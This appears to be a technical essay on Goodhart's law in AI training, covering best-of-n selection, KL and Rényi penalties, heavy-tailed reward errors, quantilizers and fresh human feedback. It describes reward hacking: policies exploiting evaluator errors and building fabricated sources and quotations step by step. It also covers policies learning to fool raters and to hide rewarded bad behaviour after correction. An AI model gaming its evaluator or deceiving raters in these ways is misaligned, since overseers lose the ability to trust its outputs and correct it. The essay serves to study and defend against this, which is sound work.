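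The same can happen with an evaluator. If 10% of outputs are good, 0.1% are false approvals, and the two groups tie for the top score, best-of-1,000 returns a bad output 1% of the time. If the false approvals score even slightly higher, that rises to 63%. An audit that counted only how many top-scoring outputs were bad could give the same result in both cases.

The scores can also rank good answers above false approvals. Suppose that 1% of outputs are excellent and outscore every false approval, while the false approvals, still 0.1% of outputs, outscore everything else. The chance of selecting a false approval is 0.9% with 10 draws and 3.5% with 100, but only 0.003% with 1,000, because 1,000 draws almost certainly include an excellent answer. In this example, the second premise holds for moderate selection but fails for strong selection.

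Iyengar proves that in all three situations, as n grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the share of good answers among the outputs with the highest attainable score. Errors at lower scores stop mattering. How reliable an evaluator is on most outputs therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe to optimize against.

The effect of choosing the highest-scoring answer varies among real scoring systems, and even between subjects within one system. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect judges and reward models. When he selected the answer with the highest Weaver score, the success rate on mathematics problems was 86–93%, compared with about 81% when judges simply accepted or rejected answers. On science questions it was only about 43%, below the 46–49% he got with a single judge's verdict.

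### Limits that hold wherever the errors lie

We rarely know how the evaluator ranks false approvals against good answers, but some limits on the share of errors hold for any ranking. If selection makes no output more than k times as likely as before, the share of errors can rise from e to at most ke.

For best-of-n, k is at most n, because an output can win only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution, which implies the same bound. If a share A of outputs scores no higher than a given output and a share B scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns that output with probability Aⁿ − Bⁿ. This is at most n(A − B), or n times the output's original probability. With e at 0.1%, best-of-10 can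 therefore return a false approval at most 1% of the time, even if an opponent chose where to place the errors. False approvals that outscore everything else almost reach this bound, as calculated above. For best-of-1,000, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap by default, but a penalty on the KL divergence supplies one when scores are bounded. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the policy multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty coefficient, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the coefficient is 0.25, no output can become more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as before, so an error share of 0.1% can grow to 5.5% at most. With a coefficient of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, too large for the cap to be useful. Quantilizers, the "error-tolerant"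 agents that Jessica Taylor proposed and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, cap the factor by design.

Developers more often know the divergence than the largest increase in any output's probability. The divergence also limits the share of errors, though much more loosely. Sort all outputs into two groups, errors and everything else. Sorting can only discard information, so the divergence between the two policies is at least as large as the divergence between their shares of the two groups. If errors made up a share e before optimization and make up a share x afterwards, the policy must have moved by at least

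$$x\ln\frac{x}{e}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-e}\ \text{nats}.$$

Moving entirely onto the errors (x = 1) requires a shift of ln(1/e) nats, which is 6.9 nats when the error rate e is one in 1,000. Much smaller shifts already allow many errors.

| Divergence from the starting policy | Largest possible error share, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Largest possible error share, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
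| 0.1 nats | 4% | 1% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 10% |
| 3 nats | 53% | 26% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% |
| 6.9 nats | 100% | 55% |

The amount of selection needed to make every selected output a mistake grows only with the logarithm of how rare mistakes are, so better evaluators give less protection than one might hope. Reducing the rate of mistakes from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the selection needed, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. At 1 nat, the same improvement lowers the largest possible share of mistakes by only about half.

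These are maximum shares, and a policy's actual share may be much lower. The divergence of best-of-10 is about 1.4 nats, which alone would allow an error share of 29%, but best-of-10 can make any output at most 10 times likelier, which limits the share to 1%. The divergence is an average, so it can stay low even if a policy makes a few outputs hundreds of times likelier, as long as most of the others hardly change. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of related measures, the Rényi divergences, which can put more weight on large increases. At the extreme of the family, only the largest increase counts, and the bound for best-of-n is log n, which again corresponds to an increase of at most n times.

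Even the figure of 1.4 nats is a maximum, because Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n is small and every output is very improbable, as with long texts.

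A limit on divergence also restricts both good and bad changes. Rao and colleagues derive essentially the same divergence for teaching a model a correct solution that it finds only once in N attempts. On the hardest tasks in the table of top marks, good answers make up 0.01% of outputs and false approvals make up 0.1%. Moving entirely to good answers therefore takes a divergence of 9.2 nats, while moving entirely to false approvals takes only 6.9. A developer who set the limit at 7 nats would allow a policy that gives only false approvals but rule out one that gives only good answers.

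### How long an error rate stays informative

An average error rate can guarantee that bad selections stay uncommon as long as selection is weak compared with the rarity of the errors. With e at 0.1%, a developer who can tolerate 5% of selections being bad can use best-of-n up to n = 50 without knowing where the errors lie. For larger n, the developer needs other evidence that bad selections will stay within 5%.

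Developers also have to estimate e, and selection magnifies any uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random outputs and finds no false approvals. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If it were 0.3% and the false approvals scored highest, best-of-1,000 would pick one 95% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to check about 60,000 outputs, find no false approvals, and be able to recognise any that appeared. Garrabrant similarly distinguishes the skill of telling 0.01% from 99.99%, which is usually enough without strong optimization, from the skill of telling 99.99% from 100%.

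The guarantee weakens quickly over many rounds of training. If each round can at most double an output's probability, ten rounds can still multiply it by 1,024, which is enough to raise a mistake rate of one in 1,000 to 100%. Measuring the mistake rate again after each round would restore the guarantee for the next one, because that round could then at most double the rate just measured.

An old error rate can still be roughly right even when it is no longer guaranteed. If good answers are common and false approvals only tie with them, the error share levels off at e/(e + p), however many outputs selection considers. Reinforcement learning is less predictable. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so the proportions of good and bad outputs among them stay the same. Without a penalty, every mixture of top-scoring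 outputs earns the same reward, so the mixture the policy reaches depends on how it learns. The effects described by Moya and colleagues then determine whether the share of errors rises or falls.

Averages over tasks can hide the worst cases. Suppose that good answers make up 10% of outputs on 99 tasks and 0.01% on one hard task, and that false approvals make up 0.1% of outputs on every task. After enough selection, about 2% of all selected outputs are bad, but on the hard task 91% are bad.

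## When the selected mistakes cancel the gain in quality

The argument's third premise is that the errors favoured by selection reduce true quality. A growing share of mistakes doesn't prove this, because selecting for high scores also favours good outputs. A rater who gives every output 2 marks too many gets every score wrong but still ranks the outputs exactly as a perfect rater would, so selecting on her scores loses no quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a case like this to show that an imperfect evaluator is not enough to make quality fall. Whether it falls depends on how error and quality are related among the highest-scoring outputs.

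### When quality and error are both normal

Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, that both are normally distributed, and that we measure each from its average. If the variances are σ²(quality) and σ²(error), the expected quality of an output with score s is

$$E[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

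If quality and error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, as in Garrabrant's example of the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth is real.

Selection still helps in both cases. With 1,000 normal draws, a perfect evaluator would find an output whose quality is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The evaluator with equal variances finds one that is 2.3 above, and the much noisier evaluator finds one that is 1.0 above. The selected output is worse than its score indicates for both of these evaluators, but more draws raise all three figures, so a developer never has a reason to stop selecting.

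*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, explains why quality rises along with error when both are normally distributed. Normal probabilities fall so fast at extreme values that one very large value is much less likely than two moderate ones. If both standard deviations are 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from 5 points of quality and 5 of error than from average quality and 10 points of error.

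### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 8 less than once in a million billion draws. If the probability of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, the variable exceeds 8 once in 512 draws. Single enormous errors are then common enough to produce most of the very high scores.

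The table compares two evaluators whose errors both have a variance of 3. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. One evaluator's errors are also normal, while the other's follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls roughly as 1/x³.

| Score above average | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
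| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed evaluator predicts quality better than the evaluator with normal errors, because most of its errors are smaller. At a score of 10, it predicts quality much worse. It also scores about one output in 900 above 10, compared with one in 3.5 million for the other evaluator. Best-of-1,000 therefore selects an output with a score above 10 about two times in three with the heavy-tailed evaluator, and almost never with the other.

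Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit. In a comment on their earlier post, the authors say they chose "catastrophic" by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network completely loses one skill while learning another. The word means that the whole gain disappears, not that the result is a disaster.

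El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when extra optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates these results and includes a benign case, in which quality has the heavier tail and optimization remains useful. "Harmful" here means that more selection gives worse outputs than less selection. In the table's last column, quality falls from 1.0 to 0.2 but stays above the average of 0.

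### What a KL penalty allows

A limit on KL divergence from the starting policy restricts how often a new policy can produce outputs that were rare under the starting one, but not how high those outputs can score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting policy have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

Suppose the starting policy's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A new policy could give outputs that score above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behave as before. Those high-scoring outputs average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, and the divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. Another policy could give outputs that score above a million one time in 100,000. The average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If scores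 were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by no more than about 0.02 standard deviations.

True quality hardly changes under either policy because at least 99% of the outputs are the same as before. The policy scores much better while staying close to its starting point, so a developer who watched only its score and its distance from that point would think training had gone well.

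The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that score and divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which could let quality grow too. They worry more about developers holding divergence at a fixed target. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its score by making its rare tricks more extreme, and can stay at the target by giving up quality elsewhere.

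Other measures of distance give more protection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergences, which count large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so it rises where the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average score has an upper limit at a fixed Rényi divergence. They show that best-of-n is less exposed than KL-penalized training, because its average score grows only as a power of log n.

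Both guarantees cover many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x³, although order 2 happens to work in this example. More importantly, they limit only the score, so the policy may still lose quality.

Zhang and colleagues also had to create heavy tails artificially, because open reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a small language model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. Raising the scores to a power this way does not change their order, so it would have made no difference to best-of-n. The heaviness of an evaluator's tail can therefore depend on the units of its scores as well as on its judgement.

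### When error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were roughly normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

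They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised a policy's average score by less than 0.03. The divergence would have been more than 13 nats, because Llama was so unlikely to write that sequence. The search covered only a tiny part of the sequence space, and the researchers measured the tails of scores, not of errors. But the result is some evidence that these reward models do not have the problem the theorem describes.

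If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimization should keep improving quality, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because error and quality are not independent, and outputs with large errors tend to be worse.

Dependence matters a great deal in the theory too. If errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores never lowers the average quality of outputs. For any given size of error, requiring a high score excludes only the lowest-quality outputs, so those that remain are at least as good on average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the earlier post, proves this and shows that without independence, selection by an unbiased evaluator can still do harm.

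In a simple case, nine outputs in ten are worth 1, and a rater scores them correctly. The rest are worth −9, and the rater scores half of them 12 points too high, at 3, and half 12 points too low, at −21. Her average score is correct at each level of quality. A random output is worth 0 on average, but best-of-10 picks an overrated output 40% of the time, so the output it picks is worth −3 on average.

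Even a milder dependence can stop progress. In Kwa and colleagues' example, the evaluator judges very good and very bad outputs exactly but is erratic about middling ones, those within 1 standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so the quality behind them cannot exceed 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way, further selection stops helping.)

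Real evaluators probably have errors of this kind. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts that complicated plans will tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge, although some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. A reviewer of the post doubted that independence was even a useful approximation. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumber humans. Likewise, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and fail completely on one that an AI system has written to manipulate her.

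Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) name these two kinds of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for the score also selects for the difference between score and quality. They model the score as quality plus normally distributed noise, and consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves outputs into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low above a certain wind speed.

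Both columns of the table are examples of regressional Goodhart, since the error is unrelated to quality. This category includes a case where selection always helps and one where the gain eventually vanishes. The manipulative proposal is an example of extremal Goodhart. Only the extremal case can make selected outputs worse than random ones, so a version of the third premise in which selection does harm, rather than just wasting effort, needs evidence that error and quality are related. Manheim and Garrabrant put failures caused by another agent with different goals in a separate category, *adversarial* Goodhart.

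### Small average errors and large losses

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on the starting policy's outputs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what a small average error guarantees about *regret*, the true quality of a good comparison policy minus the true quality of the policy that selection produces.

Suppose that score and quality both run from 0 to 1. One output in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. Half of the rest are worth 0.9 and half are worth 0.5, and the evaluator scores them correctly. The evaluator's average squared error is 0.0001. Compared with a policy that always gives outputs worth 0.9, best-of-10 has a regret of about 0.001. Best-of-10,000 selects a worthless output 63% of the time and has a regret of 0.57. Best-of-100,000 has a regret of 0.9, the maximum possible.

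The average error was small because the starting policy rarely gave the worthless output, not because the evaluator judged it well. In general, an error of size d on a share p of outputs adds p·d² to the average squared error. Best-of-n usually finds such outputs once n reaches about 1/p, and the loss is then about

$$d=\sqrt{n\times\text{average squared error}}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n can be roughly this large. An evaluator with any error on the scale from 0 to 1 can therefore fail badly if n is large enough.

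The same formula limits the average error when n is small. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n. If the average squared error is 0.0001 before selection, the evaluator misjudges the outputs chosen by best-of-25 by at most 0.05 on average, regardless of which outputs it misjudges.

Much of the 0.9 lost by best-of-100,000 is due to the method of selection. Huang and colleagues show that no method that relies on the scores and the starting policy can guarantee regret below a quarter of √(C × average squared error), where C is large if the comparison policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely gives. If good outputs make up 1% of the starting policy's outputs and the comparison policy gives only those, C is 100 and the limit is 0.025. Huang and colleagues also describe a more cautious method whose regret stays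 within a constant factor of this limit.

Rare outputs can cause the same trouble in training with a KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, in which score and quality are positively correlated under the starting policy. The third output is rare and scores highest, mainly because of a feature unrelated to its quality. As the penalty weakens, probability moves to this output. The positive correlation did not prevent this because the third output was too rare to affect the correlation much.

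### Whether quality must eventually fall

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that maximizing an imperfect score by definition raises quality no more than maximizing quality itself would. It does not follow that quality will at some point start to fall, although people often describe Goodhart's law as if strong optimization of the score must have that result.

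His argument compares two standards of quality. Suppose that under the first, score and quality agree on ordinary outputs, but some extreme output has a score of 10 and a quality of only 3. The second standard is twice the score minus the first, so it also agrees with the score on ordinary outputs, but it gives the extreme output a quality of 17. By this standard, the evaluator underrates the extreme output, and optimization works better than the scores suggest. The evaluator's record on ordinary outputs fits both standards equally well, so we cannot use it to predict whether the evaluator will overrate or underrate extreme outputs.

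Commenters replied that the second standard is contrived because its definition includes the score. One defended the usual expectation as a default, arguing that two quantities are unlikely to stay correlated far outside the range where people observed them unless there is a reason for them to. Strong optimization of national income, for example, would probably leave that range, and human flourishing would then drift back towards its average. This default is reasonable, but it implies only that the gain will vanish, not that the outcome will be worse than at the start. Predicting harm requires a further reason, such as competition for limited resources. For instance, a policy that uses most of a short answer to sound convincing has less room for correct content.

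Armstrong's reversal can also arise naturally. He gives the example of someone who cares about average welfare but tries to do the best for the worst-off person. Similarly, a reviewer who marks an essay by its weakest paragraph will never overstate the average quality of its paragraphs, so selecting essays by her marks cannot produce one whose average quality is below its mark.

Later theory allows for more than one curve. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified four ways quality can change when a system selects among finished outputs: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The last could happen in the earlier example where a few excellent answers outscore every wrongly approved one.

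Other recent theory supports the pessimistic side, at least for very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy for what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, however, even a proxy with little information can improve outcomes, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The pessimistic result concerns an agent with almost unlimited ability, which puts far more pressure on the proxy than best-of-1,000 does.

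### What a bounded scale limits

Many evaluators use a scale with a maximum score, which rules out the enormous scores in the heavy-tailed examples. If nothing can score above 10, a policy cannot raise its average much by using a trick once in 100,000 outputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore list bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

The bound has to apply to each output's score. If developers cap only the credit for the policy's average score, a few enormous scores can still raise the average to that cap with almost no divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policies then stay very close to it, and quality hardly improves.

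A bounded scale also doesn't limit how bad an output can be. The careful reviewer gives 1% of her top marks to bad outputs. Suppose a good output is worth 10 and a bad one is a program that wastes an afternoon, worth −100. The top-marked outputs are then worth 8.9 on average. If the bad program instead deletes a company's records and is worth −10,000, the average falls to about −90. The reviewer gives 10 out of 10 in both cases. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that true quality is bounded too.

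Developers can bound scores by clipping them, which means replacing every score beyond a limit with the limit. This does little harm if the extreme scores were errors, but sometimes they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits and losses have heavy tails. If its developers clip the rewards, the agent has no reason to treat a loss that would ruin the firm as worse than one that just reaches the limit.

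## What can keep training away from the mistakes

Even a serious error in the evaluator does no harm in training if the policy never produces an output that triggers it. The argument's fourth premise is that training can reach such errors. Developers can make this less likely by limiting how far the policy searches, correcting the evaluator during training, or trying to produce a policy that doesn't aim to fool anyone.

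### Errors that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can't reward an output that the policy never produces. Suppose the policy produces a particular bad but top-scoring output once in a billion samples, and training draws ten million samples. The chance that this output appears even once is about 1%. Training would need to draw nearly 700 million samples for that chance to reach 50%.

Training may never find an error that the policy is very unlikely to hit by chance. Suppose a faulty test program passes any answer that contains one particular nine-digit number. A policy that writes digits at random finds the number once in a billion tries on average. Getting eight digits right earns nothing, so training never brings the policy any closer.

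Other errors consist of parts that each score well. Suppose a rater gives extra marks for evidence but never checks it. The answer that exploits this most fully cites a source that doesn't exist and quotes an invented sentence from it, with an exact figure that settles the question. At the start of training, 1 in 1,000 answers invents a source, 1 in 1,000 of those adds an invented quotation, and 1 in 1,000 of those includes a decisive figure. Only one answer in a billion has all three, but training can reach it in three steps because each added part raises the score.

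1. Among ten million answers, about 10,000 invent a source. The rater gives them extra marks, and training makes invented sources more common until half of all answers contain one.
2. Invented quotations now appear in one answer in 2,000, or 5,000 times in the next ten million. They also earn extra marks and spread to half of all answers.
3. One answer in 2,000 now contains the decisive figure as well. The policy writes the complete fabrication 5,000 times in ten million answers, so training can reward it directly.

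Training follows this path only if every step is rewarded. If invented quotations on their own made the rater suspicious, training would make them rarer, and the policy would probably never reach the complete fabrication, however well it scored. Rare triggers in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments often disappeared similarly. To judge whether training can reach an error, a developer needs to know how the evaluator scores the outputs between the policy's ordinary behaviour and that error.

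Training a neural network also changes the probability of outputs never sampled during training, because the same parameters produce all outputs. If training rewards invented sources in answers about history, invented sources may become more common in answers about medicine too, even if no rater saw a medical answer.

The one-in-a-billion figure also holds only if the policy finds the error by chance. A capable policy may work out what the evaluator rewards before it answers, and may easily think of a trick that it would almost never produce by accident. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a system's knowledge of its evaluator can range from a rough idea of the likely tests to full access to the evaluator's code.

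Trial and error can also find weaknesses in very strong systems. The same post describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training their program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. A policy that trains against a fixed reward model gets similar practice, although nobody sets out to fool the reward model as the researchers set out to beat KataGo.

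Limited exploration also keeps good outputs out of reach. A policy that would write a certain valid proof once in a billion attempts is as unlikely to find it as the nine-digit number. Developers who want new abilities therefore have a reason to widen exploration, which may also lead the policy to the evaluator's rare errors.

### Stopping early and staying close

Developers can also stop selecting before the evaluator's errors determine which output wins. In the earlier example where one output in 10,000 was worthless but got the top score, best-of-10,000 usually picked a worthless output. Stopping at ten draws would avoid this with almost no loss of quality, because ten draws nearly always include a good output.

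Stopping early sacrifices more quality when good outputs are rare. Suppose only one output in 1,000 has a quality of 0.9 and nearly all the rest have a quality of 0.5. Selecting from ten draws then barely improves quality. The best stopping point is about 1,500 draws, where the selected output has an average quality of 0.70 and is worthless 14% of the time.

It is also hard to know when to stop. In the first example, the average score rises from 0.90 at ten draws to 0.96 at 10,000, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress. Stopping early can even make things worse. In the earlier example where a few excellent answers outscored every false approval, only a long search was likely to find one of those excellent answers.

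A separate measure of quality, such as a careful audit at regular intervals, would show when quality starts to fall. But if developers use the audit to decide when to stop a run or which settings to change, they also select for whatever the audit overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set. The pressure on the audit is probably much weaker than that on the reward model, since developers make far fewer such decisions than training makes updates.

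A KL penalty lets training continue but reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting behaviour. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's outputs are good answers and 0.1% are bad answers that the evaluator wrongly approves. Both score 1, and everything else scores 0. The table shows the best trade-off between score and penalty for two penalty strengths.

| Penalty coefficient | Good answers | False approvals | Rejected answers |
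|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34% | 3% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.4% |

The stronger penalty lowers the rate of false approvals by about 6 percentage points, but it also lowers the rate of good answers by 56 points. In both cases, one approved answer in eleven is bad. The penalty limits errors only by limiting all change, which may still be worthwhile if a single false approval could do great damage. Kwa and colleagues proved that it protects less when scores have heavy tails. It also tends to preserve any faults the policy had at the start.

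### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizers limit the search for high-scoring actions. The developer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If some actions do harm that the score misses, the expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, or 1/q times in general, even if an opponent chose which actions are harmful.

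Suppose a company's engineers propose plans whose estimated profits are normally distributed, with an average of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000. One plan in 10,000 would also destroy records worth $1 million, a loss the estimates leave out, so the hidden cost averages $100 per plan. In the worst case, all the destructive plans are among those with the highest estimates.

| Fraction sampled | Average estimated profit | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed average profit |
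|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | $2,000 | $100 | $1,900 |
| 20% | $3,400 | $500 | $2,900 |
| 10% | $3,750 | $1,000 | $2,750 |
| 1% | $4,670 | $10,000 | −$5,330 |

The best guarantee comes from sampling from about the top 20% of plans. Sampling from a smaller fraction q adds little estimated profit, while the possible hidden cost grows in proportion to 1/q. A system that always picked the plan with the highest estimate might pick a destructive one every time and lose about $1 million.

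Best-of-10 also makes no plan more than ten times as likely, but its average estimated profit would be $3,540, compared with $3,750 for the quantilizer that samples the top 10%. According to Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score under any cap on how much more likely a plan can become.

The post also explains why penalizing a system for choosing unlikely actions is not always enough. Suppose a system adds a bonus for common actions to the score and then takes the action with the highest total. It always takes the same action in the same situation, and that action could carry all the hidden harm. If there are very many actions, each with a tiny probability under the trusted distribution, there is no useful limit on the harm. A quantilizer avoids this because it spreads its choices over many actions.

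Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when the guarantee holds. He divides the true value of an action into the part that the score measures and a hidden part, and assumes that under the trusted distribution the hidden part averages no worse than −k. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

$$E[\text{score}]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

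With k at $100 and q at 20%, this gives the $2,900 in the table.

The guarantee disappears if hidden gains can be as large as hidden losses. Suppose one plan in 100 would secretly lose $1 million and one in 100 would secretly gain $1 million. These average to zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe. But if the losing plans have high estimates and the gaining plans have low ones, a quantilizer picks the losing plans more often than the trusted distribution does and never picks the gaining plans. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. When hidden gains are unlimited but hidden losses are not, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

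Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a misleading score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, so a reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. On all three tasks, agents that optimized the score did badly by the true standard, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task covered by the theory's guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the behaviour the theory describes.

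MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of the trusted distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Sampling from the top 10% can make an action at most ten times as likely, but this limit multiplies across successive decisions, as it does across repeated rounds of training. After four such decisions, a disastrous sequence that people follow once in 10,000 times could become certain.

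Strict quantilizers also take a lot of compute to run. A system that samples its actions and keeps one from the top 1% has to draw and score about 100 for each one it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this yields too little optimization for the compute it takes, and that developers would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer. One reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid repeating the sampling at every use, but thought the more serious problem was that the trusted distribution may not be safe. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

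### Fresh judgements during training

Developers can keep correcting the evaluator instead of restraining the policy. They train the policy against the reward model for a while, ask people to judge the policy's current outputs, update the reward model with the new judgements, and resume training.

Optimization makes errors easier to find in one respect. If an error appears in one output in 1,000, a check of 500 outputs has a 39% chance of including an example. If training makes the error ten times as common, the same check has a 99% chance. Raters are therefore most likely to see the errors that training exploits most, though they still have to recognise them.

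*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that fresh human feedback helps but warns that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to trick the people. In the comments, a reader challenged the first warning, arguing that the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible output. Each round of human feedback lets the policy improve a little further before the next correction, so a weak reward model would only mean that developers need more human judgements. He added that training from human feedback already works with an affordable number of judgements and seems to need fewer as models grow.

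One of the post's authors agreed with much of this. He wrote that the worst result of the standard method with regular human feedback would probably be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but not very dangerous. But he thought the number of judgements could matter a great deal. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that use any combination of 20 stylistic tricks, about a million combinations in all. It would need about a million corrections if each taught it about one combination, but 20 might be enough if each taught it about one trick in general. He saw no reason to expect the better case, because even after researchers train a model on examples that fooled it, other examples can still fool it.

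The author expected developers to need more judgements when they want a policy to do better than people. Feedback on present models mostly brings out abilities they already have, which takes relatively few judgements. Teaching a new ability would take many more, and developers would be tempted to rely on the reward model for longer between corrections. The reader replied that developers could keep collecting judgements. The author expected them to, but not fast enough.

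They also disagreed about the danger of a temporary exploit. The reader thought that a policy that exploited errors in its reward model would just be less useful, and that developers would have a commercial reason to notice and fix the problem early. The author worried that, once training had rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it. He suggested that after each round, developers collect judgements on the policy's outputs and update the reward model, then return the policy to its state before the round and train it again. The policy would then keep nothing it had learned from the errors they had just corrected. This would take extra computation and probably many more human judgements.

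Fresh judgements cannot remove the errors that people themselves repeat. A reward model's score for an output y is

$$r(y)=q(y)+b(y)+m(y),$$

where q(y) and b(y) are the true quality and the raters' persistent error, as before, and m(y) is the reward model's own error in predicting their judgement. New judgements average q(y) + b(y), so they reveal m(y) and training can reduce it. They contain no information that separates b(y) from q(y). If the reward model overrates bullet points and the raters don't, their next judgements will correct it. If the raters believe confident falsehoods, their next judgements will confirm the reward model's mistake.

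Updating the reward model on new human judgements can even make the policy better at exploiting people. Suppose the original judgements included few confident falsehoods, so the reward model never learned how much raters like them. When the policy starts to write more of them, the raters approve, and the updated reward model predicts the raters' judgements better but overrates the falsehoods more.

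The reader who defended fresh feedback acknowledged that people would still have to resist being fooled by the policy, but he considered this a different problem. He also mentioned direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. This removes one source of error, but the choices still contain the raters' own errors.

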